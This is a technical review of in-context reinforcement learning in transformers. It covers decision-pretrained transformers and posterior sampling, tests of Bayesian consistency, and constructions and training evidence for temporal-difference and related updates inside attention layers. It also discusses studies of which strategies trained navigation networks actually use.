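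The last factor is 1 if $a$ is the best action in task $M$ and 0 otherwise. In 1933, William Thompson proposed choosing actions with these probabilities. Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, draws one task from the posterior $P(M \mid D)$, the probability of each task given the evidence, and takes the best action for that task. A perfect DPT chooses each action with the same probability as Thompson sampling, without drawing a task.

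In the two-bandit example, a success on arm 1 multiplies by 4 the odds that arm 1 is better, and a failure divides them by 4.

| Record so far | Odds that arm 1 is better | Probability of choosing arm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Arm 1 succeeds | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Arm 1 succeeds, then fails | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Arm 1 fails, then succeeds | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Arm 1 succeeds twice | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |

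The order of the results makes no difference, because multiplying and dividing by 4 gives the same answer in any order.

Thompson sampling is suboptimal here. After the first success, it still pulls arm 2 one time in five. Such pulls are useful exploration in many bandits, but in this one both arms are equally informative, so there is no reason to pull the worse-looking one. Pulling the favoured arm gives an expected reward of 0.68 on the next pull, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. A perfect network trained on Q-targets would pull the favoured arm.

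### When the record gives the answer away

Lee and colleagues proved the equivalence under two main assumptions. The model must match the training distribution exactly for every possible record, and whoever collected the record must have chosen actions using only what the record already showed.

Suppose the collector knows which arm is better and pulls it three times out of four. Its choice of arm 1 is then also evidence that arm 1 is better, so one success on arm 1 gives odds of 12 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. A perfect model would therefore choose arm 1 with probability 0.92. That model would be overconfident if it collected its own experience, because its own choices of arm add no evidence about which is better. If the collector doesn't know which arm is better, random play and a learning algorithm lead to the same ideal model, provided they can produce the same records.

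Tasks with many steps need a further change, because DPT samples a new task at every step, whereas Thompson sampling draws one task per episode and keeps it. For example, an agent trained to reach the goal's row first might be in the sixth row of an unexplored ten-row room, with five rows below it and four above. Because it samples a new goal at each step, it moves down half the time and up 40 per cent of the time, so it tends to stay near the middle.

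For the proof, Lee's group therefore also gave the model its own earlier moves in the episode as input. In training, these moves are always optimal, so the model treats them as clues about the task. After one step up, it acts as if the goal were above and keeps going up. The version they tested in rooms lacked this input, so for rooms the theorem covers only an idealised version of the tested model. For bandits, the two versions are the same.

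### What the trained models did

The main bandits in Lee's experiments had five arms. Each arm's average payout was a random number between 0 and 1, and payouts varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. The transformer had four layers and trained on records of up to 500 random pulls. On 200 new bandits, it matched Thompson sampling when choosing an arm from a ready-made record. When it collected its own experience, it did about as well as Thompson sampling and UCB. It also worked on bandits with noisier payouts and bandits that paid only 0 or 1.

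In a harder test, the rewards of ten arms all depended on the same two hidden numbers. The training records came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this link, yet DPT clearly outperformed it and came close to LinUCB, which is given the arms' features in advance. DPT could learn the link because its training label was always the arm that was actually best, whereas a model trained to imitate the records would have learned to ignore it.

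Another model, trained on records that favoured the best arm, as in the example with the knowledgeable collector, behaved more like a cautious algorithm that penalises arms with few pulls. Exact inference predicts this, because a knowledgeable collector rarely pulling an arm is a sign that the arm is bad.

Lee and colleagues trained DPT on 80 goals in a 10 by 10 Dark Room with 100-step episodes and tested it on the other 20. Given a random walk that earned 1.1 points on average, DPT averaged 61.5. When the walk had reached the goal, DPT went straight there. An agent given the goal's location would average roughly 90, and DPT's shortfall probably comes from walks that never reached the goal. In another test, the goal stayed in one corner but the five controls were shuffled. DPT inferred each of 20 new arrangements from 100 random steps and played optimally.

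When DPT collected its own experience, it learned faster than algorithm distillation and finished with a higher score than RL². These comparisons may favor DPT. The algorithm-distillation model had a context of one episode, although Laskin's group had needed two to four for near-optimal learning. RL² had four episodes to adapt, compared with 40 for DPT.

Knowing the best action in advance is a strong requirement, but DPT did nearly as well with labels from agents trained with PPO. A more basic limitation is that Lee's group usually shuffled the records and omitted positional encodings, which removed information about their order. This is harmless when each observation shows everything relevant to the current situation, but DPT failed in Key-to-Door, where observations do not.

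### Guarantees for imperfect training

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replaced the assumption of a perfect model with a bound on its error. Their analysis covers any training in which a transformer predicts an expert's actions. With enough data, the transformer approaches the expert's average behaviour given what the record shows. In algorithm distillation that is the source algorithm, and for DPT it is Thompson sampling. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the difference in total expected reward is at most

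$$c\,T^2\sqrt{R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $T$ is the number of steps, and $n$ is the number of training records. $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many distinct algorithms the transformer could represent, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best of them is from the target. The bound also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss.

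$R$ measures how differently the target algorithm and the data collector act. In algorithm distillation they are the same algorithm, so $R$ is 1. For DPT it can be much larger. If Thompson sampling has settled on one of five arms and the training data come from random pulls, each further pull multiplies $R$ by 5, so ten pulls multiply it by almost ten million. Lin, Bai and Mei suggest adding some records from the expert or a similar algorithm to the training data to keep $R$ down.

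They also proved that weights exist with which a transformer whose depth grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$ can closely approximate Thompson sampling on bandits with linked arms. The transformer repeatedly refines an estimate of the hidden numbers and computes a matrix square root to get the right amount of randomness. The proof uses a slightly simplified form of attention. Similar constructions exist for LinUCB and for a method that explores small environments with several states.

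These results show how the error scales, but they don't guarantee that it is small for any particular model. In one of the group's experiments, a transformer trained on 100,000 records imitated LinUCB for 200 pulls. If we put those numbers into the corresponding bound and leave out its unstated constants, the error term exceeds 100 million, while the largest possible loss in that bandit is 2,000.

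The experiments are more encouraging. On five-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, a transformer trained on best-arm labels lost about as much reward as Thompson sampling did, and UCB beat both. Matching Thompson sampling's mediocre score is better evidence of imitation than matching a nearly perfect score would be, because many strategies could reach a nearly perfect one.

The guarantee holds only for tasks drawn from the training distribution. In early experiments, Lin, Bai and Mei found that their transformers did poorly when the rewards followed a different distribution or the run was longer. Lee's models had still worked with changed rewards, so robustness seems to depend on the setup. Lee's bound for unfamiliar task distributions grows with the ratio of a task's frequency in the test to its frequency in training, so it gives no guarantee for a task that never occurs in training.

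### Order in the memory of reward-trained networks

Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on reward in bandit tasks, so in theory the networks should approach the Bayes-optimal agent rather than Thompson sampling. On all four types of bandit, the networks behaved almost exactly like that agent. They also trained networks on ten prediction tasks, such as estimating the chance that a biased coin lands heads. Ten training runs with different initial weights all converged on nearly the same, near-optimal behaviour.

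The match between internal states was less complete. Translating the ideal agent's memory into a network's sometimes led to different outputs, probably because the networks store more than they need. The ideal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter. A network may be in a different state after each sequence, and no translation can recover that difference from the counts. Mikulik's group point out that nothing in the training penalises remembering the order.

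A network can remember the order without using it when it acts. For DPT, Chen and colleagues tested whether the order affects the choices.

### Two conditions for a Bayesian

Chen and colleagues define a posterior sampler broadly, as any model whose choices satisfy

$$\pi(a \mid D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,K(a \mid M)$$

for some set of initial beliefs about tasks and some fixed rule $K$ for acting in a known task. Thompson sampling is the case where $K$ picks the best action. A model with odd initial beliefs still qualifies, so failing the tests cannot be blamed on those beliefs.

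Any such model has to treat records with the same evidence alike. In the standard bandits, the evidence consists of the number of pulls $N_a$ and the total reward $S_a$ for each arm. If $D$ and $D'$ agree on all of these, then

$$\pi(a \mid D) = \pi(a \mid D') \quad \text{for every arm } a$$

This follows if the model treats rewards as independent draws from a suitable type of distribution. For example, if payouts have normal noise with known variance, a payout of 0.9 followed by one of 0.1 gives the same evidence about the mean as two payouts of 0.5.

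The other condition, called the martingale property, is that a model cannot expect its own beliefs to move in a particular direction. If it continues a record of $n$ steps by imagining $m$ more, its choice probabilities after the imagined steps must on average equal the present ones:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a \mid D_{n+m}) \mid D_n\right] = \pi(a \mid D_n)$$

In the two-bandit example, one success on arm 1 puts its probability at 0.8. Another pull of arm 1 would succeed with probability 0.68, raising the figure to 0.94, or fail with probability 0.32, lowering it to 0.5. The average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.8. Falck, Wang and Holmes used the same property in 2024 to show that in-context learning in GPT-4 and other language models was not exactly Bayesian.

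### The tests and their results

Chen's group trained models on five-armed bandits with normally distributed rewards, five-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, and ten-armed bandits with linked arms. To test the first condition, they compared each model's choice probabilities before and after changing a record without changing the evidence it contains. They made two kinds of changes. Sorting puts the pulls in ascending order of reward. Reward replacement gives each pull its arm's average reward plus random noise, adjusted so that each arm's total stays the same. Reward replacement would not make sense for rewards of 0 or 1, so they only sorted those records.

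Each test used 5,000 bandits, with one record per bandit, and checked whether the average change in the choice probabilities was zero. The researchers used sorting because random shuffling could change individual choices greatly and still leave the average change at zero.

DPT doesn't predict rewards, so it can't generate the simulated futures that the martingale test needs. The group therefore built two variants that do predict rewards. DPT′ also predicts the best arm's reward. GDPT trains on records of Thompson sampling and predicts each next pull and its reward, much like algorithm distillation with reward prediction added.

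| Test | Models | Tests that rejected the Bayesian condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and reward replacement | DPT, DPT′ and GDPT | 168 of 168 |
| Martingale property | DPT′ | All |
| Martingale property | GDPT | 78 of 80 |

The threshold was a 5 per cent probability that chance alone would produce such a result. Most of the probabilities were far smaller, often below $10^{-100}$. GDPT's two exceptions, at 9.9 and 9.4 per cent, were both in bandits with rewards of 0 or 1.

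The martingale results for DPT′ are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward half the time, and arm 2 gives one either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, with equal probability. A Bayesian who simulates pulling arm 2 expects a reward half the time, so its belief does not change on average. DPT′ learns only the rewards of the best arm. If it picks arm 2, it simulates a reward 90 per cent of the time, and its probability that arm 2 is better rises from 0.5 to 0.82 on average, so even a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail the martingale test here. GDPT avoids this problem because it trains on the reward that followed each pull. For both variants, though, each test drew 5,000 simulated futures from a single record, so the results cover few situations.

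Sensitivity to order seemed the likely cause, especially since Chen's models used positional encodings and Lee's originals did not. Chen's group therefore rebuilt DPT and DPT′ to ignore order by removing the positional encodings, letting every step attend to every other step, and averaging the results. This design guarantees that sorting has no effect, and it had none. But the models still failed every reward-replacement test, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test. The rebuilt models treated records with the same counts and totals differently because the individual rewards differed.

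### How large the deviation is

With 5,000 records, a test can detect very small shifts. The test statistic is

$$T^2 = 5000\,d^2$$

where $d$ is the average change in the choice probabilities, measured in standard deviations of that change across records. (With several arms, $d$ refers to the combination of arms where the shift is clearest.) For a five-armed bandit, the test rejects once $d$ exceeds about 0.04. A change that small is lost in the variation between records.

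Most of the actual shifts were well above this limit, so the deviations are systematic. Calculated from the published probabilities, the shift in DPT's choices from sorting a ready-made record of 50 pulls was about 0.32 standard deviations in the normal-payout bandit. Across all settings, DPT's shifts ranged from about 0.08 to above 0.5 standard deviations.

We still cannot tell from these figures how far the probabilities moved. If sorting typically changes an arm's probability by one percentage point, a shift of 0.32 standard deviations is about a third of a point. If it typically changes the probability by 20 points, the same shift is about six points. The test could also understate the problem, because large changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

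Chen and colleagues directly measure how far the models' choices are from those of Thompson sampling, but not how much the choices shift when the record changes. They use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two strategies give to any set of arms. They say it stayed positive for DPT′ and GDPT in the normal-payout bandits, even with ready-made records, from which both models chose nearly as well as Thompson sampling. But the distance is zero only if two strategies agree exactly, so a positive value could reflect a trivial difference. Lee's version of Thompson sampling also assumed that average payouts follow a bell curve, when they were uniform. If Chen's version made the same assumption, even a perfect DPT would differ from it.

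The similar performance is easy to explain if the deviations are modest. Moving three percentage points of probability to an arm whose average reward is 0.1 lower reduces expected reward by 0.003 per pull, or 1.5 over 500 pulls. GDPT's total loss closely followed Thompson sampling's in the normal-payout bandits, so any errors it made there added little to its loss.

The altered records were also unlike the training data. A long record in which rewards only rise would almost never occur in training, and the replacement noise had a standard deviation of about 0.58, nearly twice the 0.3 used in training. An exact Bayesian would ignore both changes, so the rejections count against exact inference. But a network could be close to Bayesian on ordinary records and fail mainly on unusual ones. Repeating the replacement test with noise of 0.3 would help check this possibility.

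The results are not evidence that the models run a general learning algorithm instead of inferring the task. UCB and the simple counting program from the beginning of this report would both pass the sorting and replacement tests, so the models' failures rule out an exact copy of either as firmly as they rule out exact Thompson sampling. Win-stay, lose-shift depends on order, but it performs too badly to explain the models' scores. The most likely explanation is that the models keep an approximate running score for each arm, which could be a rough version of Bayesian inference or of UCB.

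## Transformers that compute temporal-difference updates

In a bandit, a learner only needs a running score for each arm, because each reward depends only on the arm just pulled. In a task with many steps, a state may be valuable only because of what comes later, so the learner has to pass credit back from later states to earlier ones. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the standard way to do this. Researchers have built transformers whose fixed weights perform TD updates exactly, and have found nearly the same weights in small trained networks.

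### Two updates by hand

The value of a state is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from there on. After moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receiving reward $r$, a TD learner adjusts its estimate $v(s)$:

$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma v(s') - v(s)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the TD error, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that error each update corrects. DeepMind also used the size of the TD error to select training tasks for the Adaptive Agent.

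Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two states, A and B. Going from A to B earns a reward of 0, and returning to A earns 3. The discount $\gamma$ and the step size are both 0.5, both value estimates start at zero, and each update uses both transitions at once.

| | TD error at A | TD error at B | New value of A | New value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 3 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
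| Update 2 | 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 − 0 = 0.75 | 3 + 0.5 × 0 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.375 | 2.25 |

The first update raises only B's estimate. The second adds part of B's estimate to A's, because A leads to B. Further updates bring the estimates closer to the true values, 2 for A and 4 for B.

Most of the theory below covers only policy evaluation, where the task is to estimate values under a fixed policy and the agent has no choices to make.

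### The same updates inside a transformer

In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) constructed weights that make a transformer compute temporal-difference updates. They used linear attention, which simplifies ordinary attention by omitting the softmax. The softmax turns the match scores into positive shares that add up to one, so without it, scores can be negative.

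Each transition becomes one column of the input. From top to bottom, a column contains the features of the current state (a list of numbers describing it), the features of the next state multiplied by $\gamma$, and the reward. The final column contains the query, which is the state whose value the network has to estimate. If A has features (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), the input for a query about B is

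$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each layer then computes

$$Z_{l+1} = Z_l + \frac{1}{n}\, P Z_l M \left(Z_l^\top Q Z_l\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of transitions and $M$ is a mask that prevents the query from counting as data. The weights are in $P$ and $Q$:

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{bmatrix} -I & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

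Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the single 1 in $P$ is in the bottom right corner. Scaling $I$ in $Q$ would change the step size. With two transitions and no scaling, the step size is 0.5, as in the table.

$P$ restricts the layer to reading and changing the bottom row, which starts as the rewards. $Q$ determines how much column $i$ contributes to column $j$. If $\phi$ stands for a column's current features and $\phi'$ for its next ones, the score is

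$$\phi_i^\top(\gamma\phi'_j - \phi_j)$$

In the example, each transition's column has a score of −1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, because each state leads to the other. The query column has no next state, so its score is −1 with the column for B and 0 with the column for A.

The bottom row starts as (0, 3, 0). The first layer changes it to (0.75, 1.5, −1.5), and the second to (0.75, 0.94, −2.25). The network's output is the last entry with its sign flipped, so the estimate for B is 1.5 after one layer and 2.25 after two, the same as by hand. With A as the query, the outputs are 0 and 0.375. The first layer also replaces the rewards in the other two entries with 0.75 and 1.5, the TD errors for the second update, so the next layer can apply the same operation. A network with $L$ layers performs $L$ updates on the same transitions, and more experience adds columns without adding updates.

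Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved this for any features, any transitions and any number of layers. They tested a 15-layer version of the construction on 300 random tasks with different states, rewards and policies, and its error fell as the context grew. Similar weights implement several other methods of policy evaluation, including residual gradient, a close relative of TD.

### Whether training finds these weights

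The construction proves that suitable weights exist. It does not show that training finds them, still less that large practical agents contain them. Lin, Bai and Mei had also constructed weights for several algorithms, but Wang's group point out that those constructions are complicated and that nobody has shown that training produces them.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues therefore trained a three-layer transformer, with the same weights in every layer, on random versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem in which an agent moves along a line of states. Training optimized the network for accurate value estimates without constraining how it computed them, and all entries of $P$ and $Q$ could change.

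After 4,000 tasks, the weights averaged over 30 runs closely matched the construction, apart from an overall scale. The bottom right entry of $P$ had grown, and $Q$ had developed a negative and a positive diagonal block in the right places. The average absolute size of the remaining entries stayed near zero, so the pattern is not a result of random entries cancelling out across runs. The conclusion was the same with separate weights for each layer, with softmax attention, and on tasks based on balancing a pole on a cart. Training produced TD even though the network could equally have represented residual gradient.

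Single-layer networks learned a variant without the positive block in $Q$. That block brings in the value of the next state, which the table shows is zero in the first update, so omitting it made no difference.

The tasks also had to vary enough. When the features or the transition probabilities were the same in every task, TD did not emerge.

The group's theoretical results on training are much weaker than these experimental results. They cover one layer and average updates, and assume random features with no preferred order or sign. Under those conditions, the proof shows that weights stay in a certain family once they enter it, but not that they ever enter it.

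Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) strengthened the theory in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* by analysing how far training would move the weights on average from a given point. They proved that for the TD weights this movement shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows, so in the limit the TD weights are a global minimum of this measure. The proof assumes that all layers share their weights and that most entries are fixed in advance. It also replaces sampled experience with a list of every state and its exact transition probabilities. The estimates then converge to the true values as the network gets deeper. With $L$ layers and a discount of $\gamma$, the remaining average TD error is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest reward, or about 4 per cent of it with 30 layers and a discount of 0.9.

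Training may never reach a set of weights, even if it would stay there once it did. Without the fixed entries, training would also stay at all-zero weights, because changing either $P$ or $Q$ alone would leave the output at zero. So far, the evidence that training reaches the TD weights is experimental. Wang, Chandra and Zhang trained 30-layer networks on 20,000 random chains in each of 20 runs and found the expected pattern with only mild noise.

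They found the same pattern with Monte Carlo training, which uses the total reward observed after each state as its target. This training involves no TD updates, so those networks cannot have been reproducing the algorithm that trained them.

### From estimating values to choosing actions

To improve its behaviour, an agent has to compare actions. The classical method SARSA keeps a value for each action in each state. It moves that value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the action the agent takes next. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one. An actor-critic method has a separate policy and uses the TD errors to raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected.

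Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, constructed weights with which a single linear-attention layer performs either update. The input contains recent transitions and the numbers that currently define the value estimates (and, for actor-critic, the policy). The layer outputs new numbers, which an ordinary program uses to choose actions and collect 20 more steps of experience before running the layer again. The transformer serves only as the agent's learning rule. For actor-critic, the program also computes how to change the policy's numbers to make each action more likely. When Liang and Lai had the network do this step instead, it no longer recovered the exact update.

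They trained the layer to reproduce the numbers that SARSA or actor-critic would compute. This is closer to algorithm distillation than to Wang's training, so it is less surprising that the network learned the right algorithm. They prove that training converges exponentially fast if the weights start close enough to a solution, the tasks are varied enough, and the training steps are infinitely small. In the experiments, the weights that mattered started out small and random, and training on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions still recovered the construction.

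On 100 new tasks, the frozen layer earned almost the same reward as the classical method it had imitated. The SARSA version also worked in a grid with a cliff, a structured task unlike the random training tasks. It matched ordinary SARSA to two decimal places and found the shortest safe path. These results are good evidence that the layer learned an algorithm, and they come close to the kind of transfer Marks had asked for, although the researchers designed much of the agent by hand.

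Q-learning is harder to build because its target includes a maximum over the next actions. In *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026) used a softmax layer to average the values of the possible next actions, giving higher values more weight, and a linear layer to make the update. The average approaches the maximum as the softmax temperature falls. If two next actions are worth 2 and 1, the average is 1.73 at a temperature of 1 and 1.99 at 0.2.

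Mo's group trained the network only on the updated numbers, and the mechanism for comparing actions still emerged. They made this easier by listing the possible next actions for each transition and masking all the others. Like Liang and Lai's, the convergence proof applies only near a solution. In the worst case, the number of training steps it requires grows with the fifth power of the inverse temperature, so halving the temperature multiplies that number by about 32.

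### Softmax attention

Practical transformers use softmax attention, which cannot produce the scores of −1 in Wang's construction. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moves the subtraction to another part of the layer. Each column has two extra slots for the current state's estimated value and the next state's discounted estimated value. The layer computes each transition's TD error by adding the reward to the discounted estimate and subtracting the current state's estimate. Attention then spreads these errors to states with similar features. A second attention head copies the discounted changes to the previous column for the next layer.

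The resulting algorithm is a new variant of TD in which every estimate moves by a weighted average of all the errors in the context. It works badly if errors from other states contribute too much to a state's update. The convergence proof therefore requires more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of each state's attention weight to be on that state itself, which means more than 95 per cent at a discount of 0.9. It also requires the context to include every state. Under these conditions, the error in the estimates shrinks by a constant factor with each layer until it reaches a floor, which falls with the square root of the number of transitions.

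Xie, Chen and colleagues also proved that training leaves their weights unchanged in the limit of very long contexts and then very deep networks. The experimental evidence is weaker than for linear attention. The group fixed some entries so that the network could not overwrite its features or rewards. They report matrices averaged over five runs, taken at the point in training where the weights most resembled the construction. The signs in these matrices match the construction, positive for the reward and the next value and negative for the current value. In Liang and Lai's experiments, however, a single softmax head could not match the SARSA update.

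### Updates written into the context

Some commenters on Byrnes's essay had argued that a model can get around its limited number of layers by writing intermediate results into its context. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) proved a version of that argument in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*. Their network has one linear-attention layer, which reads the transitions and the latest value estimates, performs one TD update, and adds the new estimates to the context as another column. In the two-state example, the successive estimates would be (0, 0), (0, 1.5) and (0.375, 2.25).

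The squared error of the estimates falls by a constant factor with each note until it reaches a floor set by the limited experience in the context. This floor is roughly inversely proportional to the number of transitions. The proof assumes a small step size, values that are weighted sums of the features, and a long enough record from a process that keeps returning to all its states. The group also trained such a network on 5,000 chains, with 16 notes per chain and all weights trainable. Over ten runs, the expected blocks grew and the other entries stayed small.

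This removes the limit on depth, at least for policy evaluation. But the notes in the proof are lists of exact numbers, whereas a language model has to write its notes in words and symbols from a fixed vocabulary.

### How much of the record the updates need

*Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, derives the smallest context that still allows exact TD. In its version of the algorithm, the estimates after $L$ updates are the sum of the vectors

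$$r,\quad \gamma P r,\quad (\gamma P)^2 r,\quad \dots,\quad (\gamma P)^{L-1} r$$

where $r$ now lists the average reward in each state and $P$ the transition probabilities, both estimated from the record. The minimum number of columns is the number of independent directions among these vectors. In the two-state example, the vectors are (0, 3), (1.5, 0), (0, 0.75) and so on. They alternate between two directions, so two columns are enough for any number of updates. If both states paid 3, all the vectors would point the same way and one column would do.

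The result assumes a fixed policy, a record that includes every state, and a linear readout of the values. Below the minimum, the worst-case error can fall slowly as columns are added. With a discount of 0.99, for example, doubling the number of columns only about halves the error until there are roughly 100 columns. Compression can still save a lot of memory. On a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, a record of 320,000 steps took up 21,250 KiB, and a compressed context of 117 KiB gave the values with an error of at most 0.011.

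Ordinary training did not produce this compression. With 24 columns, trained softmax transformers still had errors of 0.5 or more, compared with 0.03 to 0.10 for hand-built ones.

The same work shows why correct final values do not determine exactly which update a network performs. With a step size of 0.25, the values in the two-state example would still end at 2 and 4, but the intermediate values would differ. In one experiment, networks trained only on their output after 30 updates came within 0.04 of TD's answer on new tasks, while their intermediate estimates were off by as much as 0.63. Training on every intermediate estimate recovered the TD weights much more accurately. These findings are consistent with those of Wang, Chandra and Zhang, who trained only on the final output but rescaled their matrices before comparing them, which hides differences in step size.

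### Why larger agents remain an open question

Fixed weights can therefore run a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In these small networks, the evidence is stronger than a behavioural test could provide, because a network with exactly the TD weights would run TD on any chain in the right format, including untested ones.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang write that the only plausible explanation for Laskin's reversed-bandit result is some reinforcement-learning process inside the network. The TD results show that such a process is possible, but task inference could also explain the bandit result.

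The Adaptive Agent was also trained very differently from Wang's networks, which had to estimate values in random chains, where TD is a natural solution. The agent was trained to earn reward in XLand, where inferring the task could be enough. Its input contained one vector per step, so to compute TD updates it would have had to learn to pair each state with the next one, whereas the states are already paired in Wang's input format.

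Plain TD would also be slow in XLand. Each update passes credit back by one step, and the agent has only six layers for episodes of up to 300 steps. Stored values from earlier steps might let the computation continue from one step to the next, but it would be simpler for the agent to remember which objects it had combined.

There is already some evidence that language models do not use TD to improve in context. Kwon and colleagues found that deleting the rewards from the context barely affected the models' improvement. A TD learner whose value estimates start at zero would never change them without rewards.

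## Identifying the strategy a trained network uses

A transformer that learned by temporal-difference updates would have to hold value estimates in its activations. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From memories to maps*, looked for such estimates in a transformer trained to navigate, and for signs that it planned routes step by step. They concluded that it used neither temporal-difference learning nor step-by-step planning in the standard form. It used methods that suited the geometry of its environments, and it stored partly worked-out answers alongside its memories.

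### Angles and tags

Fang and Rajan trained the network in the same way as a decision-pretrained transformer, on records of exploration collected in advance. Each step entered the context as one "memory token" containing the state, action, next state and reward. The environments were 5 by 5 grids and tree-shaped mazes with seven layers. The observations that marked each place changed between environments, so the network could not reuse a map from an earlier one.

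The researchers tested for value-based learning with linear decoders, which are simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's activations. They tested for planning by estimating how much each memory contributed to the chosen action and by blocking the network's attention to particular memories. A network that plans a route at decision time needs the memories along that route, so blocking them should disrupt its choice. The results fitted neither of the two standard accounts, value-based learning and planning.

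In the grids, the network combined the remembered steps into a map and chose its action from the angle between its current square and the goal. For example, if the goal is three columns to the right and one row up, moving right is a good choice whatever the squares in between look like. The network took shortcuts more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 2 per cent expected by chance. It could not have found these shortcuts by repeating the routes in its record.

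In a tree maze, where angles don't help, the network tagged the memory tokens on the path of left and right turns from the entrance to the goal. At a junction on this path, it took the turn that led towards the goal. Anywhere else, it went back up to the parent junction by default. This rule always gives the shortest route, because a tree has only one route between any two places, and from anywhere off the tagged path, the route to the goal starts by going up. A full tree with seven layers has 127 places, but the path to the goal has at most six turns.

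These conclusions are based on interventions as well as correlations. Fang and Rajan removed parts of the proposed mechanism to see whether the network needed them, and kept only those parts to see whether they were enough. They describe memory as a computational resource because the tokens store both raw experience and the results of earlier computation.

The network clearly learns something new in each environment, but its learning procedure relies on features that all the training environments shared, so it would not generalize far. A wall across the grid could make the angle misleading, and in a maze with loops, going up would sometimes be a detour.

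### Replaying a route and working one out

This counts as learning even though the network mostly looks things up, because the memories it retrieves come from the new environment. An agent that only replays behaviour stored in its weights during training has learned nothing about its current task.

Neuroscientists have long treated retrieval as a learning method. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, Lengyel and Dayan (2007) studied what they call episodic control, in which a simulated learner stores the sequence of states and actions that led to a larger reward than it expected. If it later reaches a state in a stored sequence, it follows that sequence again. If several stored sequences contain that state, it follows the most rewarding one.

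Lengyel and Dayan compared episodic control with a planner that builds a statistical model of the environment and searches through it. With unlimited computing power, the planner was better. When they added noise to the planner's calculations to represent limited working memory, episodic control performed better early in learning, and its advantage lasted longer in more complex environments. However, its final performance was poor, and extra experience barely improved it. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016) applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning and found that it still worked well in 3D environments where the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state.

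Replaying a sequence is much more limited than consulting individual transitions. Suppose an agent has walked from A through B to a reward at C, and on another trip from D through B to E, where it found nothing. It now starts at D. Episodic control has nothing to replay, because D is not part of the rewarded sequence. An agent that consults transitions can combine the step from D to B with the step from B to C and reach the reward by a route it has never walked.

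Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, built a network that stores each transition as a separate memory and applies the same attention operation to all the memories several times before acting. They tested it in neighbourhoods made from street photographs, where it received images of its location and its goal. Each time it reached the goal, it got a new one. In a city left out of training, it reached 28.7 goals in 200 steps, while earlier agents with memory reached at most 14.5. It also did well in neighbourhoods with nine intersections after training only on ones with five.

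After one round of attention, decoders could recover the distance to the goal only for places near it. With each additional round, they could recover it for more distant places. This resembles value iteration, a classical planning method that starts from the goal and works out the value of places further and further away.

Fang and Rajan contrast their findings with this result. The design of the networks may explain some of the difference. Ritter's group added the agent's current location only after the repeated attention, because they hoped the network would compute something like a map of values. A street network also lacks the regular geometry that makes angles and tags sufficient.

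The training objective can matter as much as the architecture. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on grid navigation. The copy trained to predict random walks developed a map-like representation of space, but used a simpler heuristic when the context was short. The copies trained to produce shortest paths relied on explicit directions in their input at every layer.

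### Histories on which strategies disagree

Researchers often have to infer an agent's strategy from its choices alone, which can mislead them. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that strategies without any model of the environment can look like planning in the two-step task, a neuroscience test that Wang's recurrent agent seemed to pass. A better test needs situations in which the rival strategies would lead to different choices.

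In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (October 2026) set out to find such situations systematically. Their agent has to identify one of four hidden targets and can use six tools before answering. The prompt gives the initial probability of each target, the penalty for using each tool, and how likely each tool result is for each target. A correct answer earns up to 1 point, reduced slightly for the tools used, and a wrong one earns nothing. The agent receives the tools' results but no rewards, so the task is closely related to in-context reinforcement learning but not an instance of it.

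The task is small enough for a program to compute the optimal policy. Let $b(g)$ be the probability of target $g$ given the results so far. The values of answering $g$ and of calling tool $e$ are

$$Q(\text{answer } g) = b(g), \qquad Q(\text{call } e) = \delta^{c_e} \sum_y p(y \mid e)\, V(b_{e,y})$$

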